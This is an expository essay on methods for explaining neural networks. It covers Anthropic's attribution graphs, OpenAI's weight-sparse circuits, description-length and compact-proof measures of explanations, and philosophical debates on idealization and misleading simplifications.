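A whole attention head or MLP may do many unrelated jobs, which makes it an awkward unit of explanation. Individual neurons often have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic therefore trained a substitute for a model's MLPs that is made of features. Features are patterns of internal activity that seem to represent properties of the input.

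The substitute is called a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the same information as the MLPs and learns to reproduce their outputs while using only a few features at a time. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training reduces the following quantity:

Σ ‖*ŷ*ₗ − *y*ₗ‖² + a penalty for using many features

Here *y*ₗ is the output of the MLP in layer *l*, *ŷ*ₗ is the transcoder's reconstruction of it, and the sum covers all the layers. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active, and its error was about 21.7 per cent.

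Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy prompts, using only those that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, the replacement disagreed with the original too often to be a very reliable guide to it.

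They therefore make two changes when they study a particular prompt. First, they add error nodes, which supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and the reconstructed ones. Second, they freeze two sets of numbers at their values from the original run: the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier token, and the scaling factors, which keep the activations in a suitable range. The resulting local replacement model matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt.

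This match depends on error nodes, which add whatever number is needed to correct the result. Nothing in the graph explains where those numbers come from. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. They tested the local model by making the same changes to its activations and to the original model's. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

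The cross-layer transcoder can also make a computation look shorter than it is. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen strengthen one another. The cross-layer transcoder puts all this into features at the first layer. On one sample prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfaithful if the original model uses the longer chain.

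### What the attribution graph contains

An attribution graph shows how the features contributed to one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest outputs. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each feature is simply a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the value

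*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of *s* and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the strength of its connection to *t* on this prompt.

Freezing attention makes this calculation possible, but it can remove the most interesting part of the explanation. Suppose a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably drew on that word because it had followed "Aunt" the first time, but the graph does not show this. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B but leaves out how the model picked 1945 over the other dates.

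Error nodes can hide just as much of the computation. In one test, the model refused a request, written in scrambled words, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

Two scores measure this gap. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes other than error nodes. On one sample prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the completeness score was 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

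### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues reduce it as follows:

1. Ignore whether each edge is positive or negative, and scale the edges so that those leading into any node add up to 1.
2. Calculate each node's influence by adding up the strengths of all its paths to the output. The strength of a path is the product of its edges.
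3. Keep the most influential nodes until they account for 80 per cent of the total influence.
4. Apply a similar rule to the remaining edges, with a threshold of 98 per cent.

For the second step, a computer can add up the strengths of all the paths without listing them. If the matrix *A* contains the scaled edges, *A*² gives the strengths of all two-step paths, *A*³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The sum *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … equals (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix.

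Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG", different thresholds gave these results:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

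Removing the first 99 nodes lowers completeness by 0.04, while removing the last 28 lowers it by 0.12. Ameisen and colleagues call their default thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. Many pruned graphs still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many for a person to take in at once.

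### From a graph to a sentence

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state or has memorised a link between the two cities.

After computing and pruning the graph, they grouped related features by hand into "supernodes". "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated others that promote the name of a capital. Both paths led to features that promote "Austin". A one-sentence summary would be that the model infers that Dallas is in Texas and then outputs the capital of Texas.

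Each stage of this process loses something. The transcoder leaves part of the MLPs' computation in error nodes, and the frozen attention patterns leave out why the model used "Dallas" and "capital" to produce its answer. Pruning removes many small influences, and grouping removes differences between features. For example, one of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas, but only its connection with Texas matters here.

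The sentence also omits a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues found direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so the model uses these as well as the two-step path. They also found a feature that makes "Austin" less likely in places where it is the likely next token. The sentence is true but incomplete, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the model uses only the two-step path.

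Researchers have to group features partly because individual features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Researchers judge which features belong together by their role in the prompt, so two careful people might draw different diagrams from the same graph.

The published completeness and replacement scores apply to graphs that few readers will study, so they don't measure how much is missing from these diagrams and the accompanying sentences, which most readers will remember. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score the diagrams, because the diagrams omit features that are necessary but "boring", such as those that indicate that a prompt is about mathematics. Omitting them is sensible when writing for human readers.

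Experiments on the original model provide a more direct check. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker, the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state, though they don't show how much the shortcut contributes.

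Some successful experiments of this kind are weaker evidence. The method guarantees some direct effects of one feature on another, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the output. They also often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original activation, because setting them to zero didn't change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism. In a more systematic test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the predicted and measured effects of one feature on another.

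Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers write that a faithful description would apparently require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

### Adding attention to the graph

Anthropic's researchers soon began to explain the attention patterns that earlier attribution graphs had frozen. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes these patterns in terms of features and adds this information to the graphs. An attention head multiplies a list of numbers from the current token (the query) by a list from an earlier token (the key), and the result determines how much the head draws on that earlier token. Each list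 is roughly a sum of contributions from features, so a researcher can divide the product among pairs of features. In the "Aunt Sally" example, one such pair might be "this word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt".

The drawback is the number of feature pairs a single head can combine, which is 10,000 if 100 features are active on each of two tokens. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) credit Kamath and colleagues with progress but say the results are not usually simple circuits, because a model may spread one job across many heads.

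*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a way to divide the query into interpretable parts. The attention score is then the sum of each part's contribution and a remainder, so researchers can see how much of the score they haven't explained. Both methods can make an explanation cover more of the computation, but they do so by giving the reader more to study.

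### Training networks with fewer connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained networks to be easier to explain. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

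They tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a given accuracy while every other node stayed fixed at its average activation. At the same accuracy, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense network with similar overall ability.

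The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the network outputs the matching mark. By contrast, Gao and colleagues say that earlier circuits made from features of ordinary language models had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

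This is the clearest sign that circuits can become smaller without scoring worse. But the score measures how well a circuit does a task, not how closely it follows the network. A circuit that gave the right answer where the whole network made a mistake would still score well. Gao and colleagues checked that deleting a circuit severely harmed the network's performance. They accept that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

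Their predictions of the network's mistakes are more convincing. In another task, the network has to close a simple Python list with one bracket and a list inside a list with two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average. As they expected, the whole network wrongly closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and dense networks of similar ability did the same. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list could also make the network close the list with two brackets.

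These small circuits still explain only part of what their components do. The circuit for quotation marks uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its main components to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, spent about a day interpreting each one, and had to remove some unnecessary nodes by hand.

The larger drawback of sparse networks is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build the most capable models this way. They have instead tried training a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense network's activations, the dense network became much more likely to output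 the other type. A similar experiment on when to write a colon had a weaker effect.

Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges to study narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, in larger models. They also acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, just as the ringing of the alarm with 20 detectors has none.

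## Can the trade-off between accuracy and brevity be measured?

Gao and colleagues compared circuits by their size at a fixed accuracy, and Ameisen and colleagues recorded how much completeness a graph lost as they pruned it. Both used units that suit one method, such as nodes and edges. Other researchers have looked for a more general measure of how much accuracy is worth giving up for a shorter explanation.

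### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, argues that a person understands something better if she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. For example, one of his logic students might recite a 30-step proof just after cramming for an exam. Wilkenfeld has never memorised the proof, but he can rebuild it from a few rules and strategies. A friend of his once memorised a whole proof for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step in the middle.

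An obvious objection is that a zip program probably compresses a network's weights better than any current interpretability method, but doesn't explain anything. The forum post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* credits this objection to a user called jake_mendel.

Wilkenfeld answers this by counting only compression that a person could use. A computer can store a proof as a pattern of repeated symbols, but it would be very surprising if a human could. The forum post proposes a different requirement, local decodability, which means that a reader can answer a question about one part of the network by consulting a small part of the explanation. Standard zip files don't allow this. A third reply is that zip programs find the wrong regularities. One commenter guesses that they mostly exploit the wasteful way computers store numbers, and suggests zipping random numbers to see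 if they shrink as much. Another points out that four weights such as 0.588, −0.809, 0.809 and 0.588 may rotate a point by a fixed angle (here 54 degrees), which a zip program would not detect.

The post also mentions a theorem about codes that let a reader recover any bit of a message by looking at only two positions. The length of these codes must grow exponentially with the length of the message. The post suggests that understanding may face a similar conflict between brevity and easy access. However, the theorem is about codes that still work after the encoded message is damaged. If a message is stored undamaged, a reader can look up any bit directly, so the theorem is weak evidence about explanations.

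Wilkenfeld's answer seems the best of the three, but it means that measuring understanding requires finding out what people can do with a file as well as how large it is.

### Counting in bits

The description length of something is the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write it down in an agreed code. According to the minimum description length principle, which Wilkenfeld adopts, the best hypothesis *H* about some data *D* is the one that minimises

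*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*)

The first term is the length of the hypothesis, and the second is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data exactly.

Suppose the alarm network has 20 detectors instead of three, and rings when at least *k* of them are on. A table of its answers takes one bit for each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. A reader who knows that the alarm follows a threshold rule needs only five bits to learn *k*. If the network broke the rule on 100 inputs, identifying each exception would take 20 bits, or 2,000 bits in all. The rule and its exceptions would still be about 500 times shorter than the table. For the alarm that rings for a random half of its inputs, probably no rule with its exceptions would be shorter than the table.

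Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a similar calculation in *Evaluating Explanations*, which sets out a framework of "explanatory virtues", or properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, unification (connecting separate observations) and fruitfulness (success with new data). Another virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes when Persephone visits Hades would explain winter equally well with other characters. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to change, because every detail contributes to its predictions.

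Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this idea as

*hv*(*E*) = log *Acc*(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *Acc*(*E*) is the probability of the observed data if the explanation *E* is true, and *k*(*E*) is the explanation's complexity (not the alarm's threshold). An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase *hv*. An outcome with probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits to encode. So if complexity is also in bits, *hv* is simply the total description length with a minus sign, and the explanation with the highest *hv* is the one with the shortest total.

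The formula determines how much extra accuracy justifies a longer explanation, and that amount depends on how much data there is. If an extra clause adds 20 bits to the explanation and saves a tenth of a bit per observation, it is worth including for 300 observations but not for 100. The test also compares an explanation only with similar ones, so an explanation can pass and still be worse than a completely different one.

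The result also depends on how researchers measure complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider counting the things an explanation mentions, measuring its description length, and finding the shortest program that could generate it, which is impossible in general. Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how few features it uses at a time. A larger dictionary of features can reduce that number, but identifying each feature then takes more bits, about 20 in a dictionary of a million features compared with 10 in a dictionary of a thousand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and removed the incentive to keep splitting features into narrower ones.

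### Turning an explanation into a proof

Most accounts of a mechanism don't assign a probability to anything, so they are hard to put into this formula. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) scored them another way in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They turned an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number *b*, then judged the proof by its length and its tightness, which is *b* divided by the network's true accuracy.

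The longest proof is in effect a full trace of the network running on every possible input. It gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works. The shortest proof states that the accuracy is at least zero, which is true of any network.

An explanation can shorten a proof without making it less accurate, as the network with 20 detectors shows. As before, *s* is the sum of the inputs, but the hidden units are now *h*₁ = max(0, *s* − *k* + 1) and *h*₂ = max(0, *s* − *k*), and the output is *h*₁ − *h*₂. Running every input takes 1,048,576 cases. But someone who has checked that all 20 weights are 1 knows that the output depends only on how many detectors are on, and so needs only 21 cases, from *s* = 0 to *s* = 20. Both proofs show that the network is always right.

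Gross and colleagues tried this on real but very small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these models, which gave the right answer, on average, for 99.92 per cent of the 16,777,216 possible inputs. Each had a single attention head and no MLP. The head gave any number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest usually dominated, and the head copied it to the output.

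Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a program that calculates a bound from a model's weights and a general argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy. They estimated a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the model, the program calculates the bound as if that part behaved in the most harmful way possible, which they call pessimal ablation.

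Some of their results, averaged over the 151 models, were as follows:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Run only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Treat groups of those inputs together | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
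| Simplify the model in several further places | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It works because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Roughly, if repeating any single smaller number can't cause an error, a mixture of smaller numbers can't either.

The third proof relies on more of the explanation. Because the head draws very little on numbers far below the largest, the proof can treat them all as one group and assume the worst case for them. The fourth proof takes the worst value of each part of the calculation separately, even when those values could not occur together. Avoiding this doubles the guaranteed accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer.

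Overall, shorter proofs gave looser bounds. They also left less of the model unexplained, as measured by how many numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour fully. This count fell from about a billion for the longest proof to about 8,000 for the third. Gross and colleagues also found that, when length stayed the same, greater faithfulness went with tighter bounds. Several proofs assume that a number's size alone determines how much the head draws on it. The more accurate this assumption was for a given model, the tighter the bound tended to be, but even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, its accuracy accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation.

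A short proof with a tight bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, because unlike a test on sample inputs, it can't succeed by luck. A loose bound is weaker evidence against an explanation, since whoever wrote the proof may have combined the worst cases badly. These models were in fact over 99 per cent accurate, even when the proof guaranteed only 28 per cent accuracy.

### Small errors that add up

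Real networks rarely have weights of exactly 1. Suppose each of the 20 weights may be anywhere from 0.99 to 1.01, and both hidden units use the same weights. The sum could then be off by up to 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, so the output is at most 0.2 when fewer than *k* detectors are on and at least 0.8 otherwise. An alarm that rings when the output is above 0.5 remains always right, and the short proof still works.

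With 50 detectors, the sum could be wrong by up to 0.5. The two ranges now meet at 0.5, so the proof no longer guarantees the right answer when exactly *k* − 1 or *k* detectors are on. If *k* is 25, this happens for about 22 per cent of inputs, so the guaranteed accuracy falls from 100 to 78 per cent.

A better proof would use the fact that a detector's weight matters only when the detector is on. With about 25 detectors on, the error is at most about 0.25, so the alarm is always right. This proof is barely longer, but its author has to understand the network slightly better. Even this proof fails for thresholds of 50 or more.

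The network itself would probably be fine. If the errors in 50 weights were independent and spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, they would mostly cancel out, and their sum would typically be about 0.04. But a proof has to cover the case where they all have the same sign.

Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem, which they call compounding structureless errors. To determine how much the head draws on each number, the model multiplies several matrices together. A simple approximation to their product was very accurate. But when the researchers approximated the matrices one by one and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying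 by much, and they say that none of the proofs gave them a qualitatively new insight into the models.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded this work, but ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls proofs about large networks unworkable in the long term. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts of the network, and proving that something has no structure is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although that is a reasonable guess if the digits behave as if random.

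ARC would allow this kind of guess, which it calls a heuristic explanation. The person making it assumes there is no further structure until someone points it out. ARC reports that, for the model that picks the largest number, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

ARC scores these explanations by adding two kinds of surprise, both measured in bits. The first is how much the explanation assumes, and the second is how surprising the behaviour remains to someone who knows the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit looks random, but it always outputs TRUE.

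| What someone has noticed | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each TRUE across the 256 possible inputs is as surprising as a coin landing heads. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the second row removes much of the surprise. The last row removes all of it, because the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so one of them must be TRUE.

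The third row shows a difficulty with using the score to search for explanations. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates is most of the work of finding the explanation, but it improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so someone could easily decide that the pattern wasn't worth pursuing.

An estimate is also a poor substitute for a guarantee when the danger is something nobody has noticed. An auditor looking for a backdoor can't safely assume that the network has no structure beyond what has already been found. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching thoroughly for structure, partly during training.

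### Later work on compact proofs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two more studies that use compact proofs, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025). Wu et al. studied networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Two earlier teams had given explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. A method that scores each explanation could be useful in such a case.

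In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuits, and judged the proofs promising because they reward accuracy and simplicity directly. Jaburi had written part of one of Gross and colleagues' proofs, so he wasn't a neutral judge. He and Ayonrinde also noted that nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Jaburi was still presenting the method in 2026, in a seminar with the same title as the original paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

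### Building an explanation from parts

Gauderis and colleagues return to description length in a more recent proposal, compositional interpretability. They say a good explanation should be concise, faithful to each part it covers, and compositional, meaning that people can understand the whole from its parts and how they fit together. A user decides how much error is acceptable and then looks for the simplest explanation within that limit, rather than combining accuracy and brevity into one score.

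An explanation's complexity can be divided into a representation cost and an interpretation cost. The representation cost covers the parts of the network and the connections between them. The interpretation cost is the difficulty of matching those parts to concepts a person has.

They calculate the first measure, in bits, for a small classifier that takes 64 inputs and scores two animals and two colours. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each component or connection. As a single block, the classifier has 256 weights and three components or connections, which take 2,096 bits. A version with separate parts for animals and colours, in which the colour part also reads a signal meant for animals, takes 1,824. Removing that unnecessary connection reduces the total to 1,744. This smallest version is also the easiest to understand, because nothing about animals affects the choice of colour.

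Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits per item matters less than the order of the results, but changing that number can also change the order. If each component or connection took 80 bits instead of 16, the single block would take 2,288 bits and the separated version 2,320. The single block would then score better, even though it explains less.

Gauderis and colleagues also accept that a shorter description isn't always easier to understand. Compression improves an explanation only if the reduction in length outweighs any added difficulty of interpretation. One way to ensure this is to choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people find easier to interpret, but this requires already knowing which structures those are. The paper offers theorems and a small calculation but no tests with readers, and it acknowledges that researchers have studied how hard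 descriptions are to interpret much less than how long they are.

### The reader's concepts and question

Description length depends on what the reader already knows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write it as |*E*|_*B*, the length of the explanation *E* given the background theory *B*. "The alarm rings when an odd number of detectors are on" is a short explanation for an adult, but a small child would first need to learn what an odd number is. Compact proofs don't measure this difference. Gross and colleagues leave the general argument out of a proof's length because it is much shorter than the computation, even though the argument is the part a person would read.

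A short answer can also be enough without compressing anything. Wilkenfeld gives the example of his six-year-old daughter, who knows that he is late because a meeting ran long. He argues that his spouse, who has been stuck in meetings before, understands his lateness better because she can infer more from the same explanation. That may be right, but the explanation still fully answers his daughter's question.

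The question also matters for the alarm with 20 detectors. Its owner wants to know when it will ring and needs only the five bits that specify *k*. A technician who wants to know which detector's weight has drifted from 1 needs the list of weights. If the drift is too small to change any answer, the rule and the list predict the alarm equally well on all 1,048,576 inputs. A measure based on those predictions would therefore score the rule higher for both people because it is shorter, even though it doesn't help the technician.

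## When does a simplified explanation mislead?

Suppose an engineer tells the owner of the alarm with 20 detectors that every weight is exactly 1, although the weights range from 0.99 to 1.01. She has gone from abstraction to idealization, because her statement is false. It still helps the owner see that the network simply counts detectors, and errors this small never affect whether the alarm rings. But it would mislead the technician looking for a weight that has drifted.

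A true explanation can also mislead by leaving something out, like the one that omitted Claude 3.5 Haiku's shortcut from Dallas to Austin. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) distinguishes intentional from unintentional deception, and traces deceptive explanations to technical limitations, cognitive biases and organisational priorities as well as malice.

### Falsehoods that help

Physics students learn the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, where *P* is a gas's pressure, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* its temperature and *R* a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. The philosopher Catherine Elgin points out in *True Enough* (2017) that no such molecules exist. Yet the law is nearly right at low pressure and high temperature, and learning it helps students understand gases better. The van der Waals equation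 accounts for the molecules' size and attraction and is more accurate, but it is harder to use.

Strevens defends this kind of falsehood because it concerns something that makes no difference. When physicists set the interactions to zero, they show that the interactions hardly matter under these conditions, which a more accurate equation would obscure.

In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik defends false assumptions even about factors that affect the outcome. She argues that complex systems contain far more causal patterns than a person could follow, so scientists have to distort some to show others. For example, biologists use a model to explain how vampire bats that have fed could evolve to regurgitate blood for those that have not. In the model, bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes that the population is infinite and reproduces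 asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect evolution, so Strevens's reason doesn't cover these assumptions. They are useful because they remove other influences that would obscure the benefit of returning favours.

### A simple stand-in for a network

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes two ways an explanation of an AI system can fail. It can be faithful but unusable, or appealing but only weakly connected to what the model did. Many tools try to avoid both by fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network's outputs. Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that the resulting explanations must be wrong.

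Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection and sets it out as follows:

1. The surrogate computes a different function from the network.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs.
3. A surrogate with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So surrogates don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

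Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because the gas law and the bat model have the same faults and still help people understand gases and bats.

His main example is LIME, a popular tool that explains one output at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. It then reports which parts of the input had the most influence. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a system for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background.

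Suppose we apply a simplified version of this method to the alarm with three detectors. The input is (1, 1, 0), and the method considers only inputs that differ from it in at most one detector. The linear model *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the states of the first two detectors, matches the network perfectly on these inputs but not on those further away.

| Input | Detectors changed | Network | Linear model |
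|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 0 | −1 |

Fleisher finds three benefits of idealization in LIME, and all three apply here. The linear model is simpler than the network. Its weight of zero for the third detector shows that this detector made no difference. It also focuses on small changes, which are often the ones people can make. A loan applicant, for instance, may be able to earn slightly more but not ten times as much.

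The comparison with physics is weakest for flagging. Physicists know that molecules interact, so they take the zero to mean that the interactions don't matter here. The building manager doesn't know how the network works, and might take the zero literally and disconnect the third detector. The alarm would then stay silent if smoke reached only the first and third detectors.

Fleisher also considers the objection that we can't check a surrogate against a network we don't understand. He replies that scientists face much the same problem with evolution and the climate, and that they judge their models by predictions and other signs of success. A network is easier to check than the climate because a researcher can run it on any number of inputs. But he admits that surrogates may often fall short at present. LIME and a similar tool, SHAP, can disagree about which features mattered most for the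 same output. He also holds that if a bank tells an applicant it refused her because of her income, her income should be the real reason. His argument therefore shows that a false model can provide understanding, but not that any particular one does.

### Telling idealization from deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, but thinks researchers need a way to tell good falsehoods from bad ones. She contrasts the gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to measure nitrogen pollution. To reduce computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the 5 km limit was later dropped.

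Sullivan proposes examining an idealization's purpose, the scientific practice it belongs to, the values behind that practice, the rules that put those values to work, and how users receive the explanation. She starts from Strevens's rule that a model should distort only what makes no difference. The ideal gas law satisfies this rule at low pressure, and physicists can make it more accurate by adding correction terms, each of which contributes less than the one before. Sullivan concludes that the leading methods for explaining neural networks often fail, including LIME-style scores and explanations of what change would have reversed a decision. She cites tests in which the best method of scoring features agreed with the network only about 85 per cent of the time. In her view, that figure isn't enough to judge the method without knowing what the other 15 per cent contains.

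These arguments suggest that a falsehood in an explanation is acceptable if the people relying on the explanation know about it, someone has established where the explanation stays close enough to the truth, and within those bounds the falsehood doesn't change the answer to the user's question. The last condition is looser than Strevens's rule, because it allows the infinite population of bats. The nitrogen model's 5 km limit fails this condition, even though the modellers chose the limit themselves, because people used the model to compare roads with farms.

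### Accurate until the data change

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) described a failure of the second condition in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Researchers often interpret a neuron in BERT, a language model from Google, by reading the sentences that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with several collections of text. They found that the top sentences for a neuron, or for a combination of neurons, could seem to share a simple theme in one collection and a different theme in another. They attributed this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrowness of the collections. If a neuron responds to ten themes and a collection contains only one of them, all the neuron's top sentences from that collection will have that theme.

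*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) measured a similar problem in small transformers trained to match brackets. In a sequence such as "([]){}", each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The training data consisted of 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network was perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets, almost perfect on new arrangements, and about 75 per cent accurate on deeper nesting.

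Friedman and colleagues then simplified the keys and queries that determine which earlier bracket the second layer draws on. One common method keeps only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most. With four directions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100 per cent of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, it often went wrong where the original succeeded, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated how well the original handles them.

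A different simplification had the opposite effect. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer draw on only one earlier bracket at a time, the simplified model matched the original in every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A simplified model can therefore make the network look either worse or better than it is, so allowing for error in only one direction wouldn't be enough.

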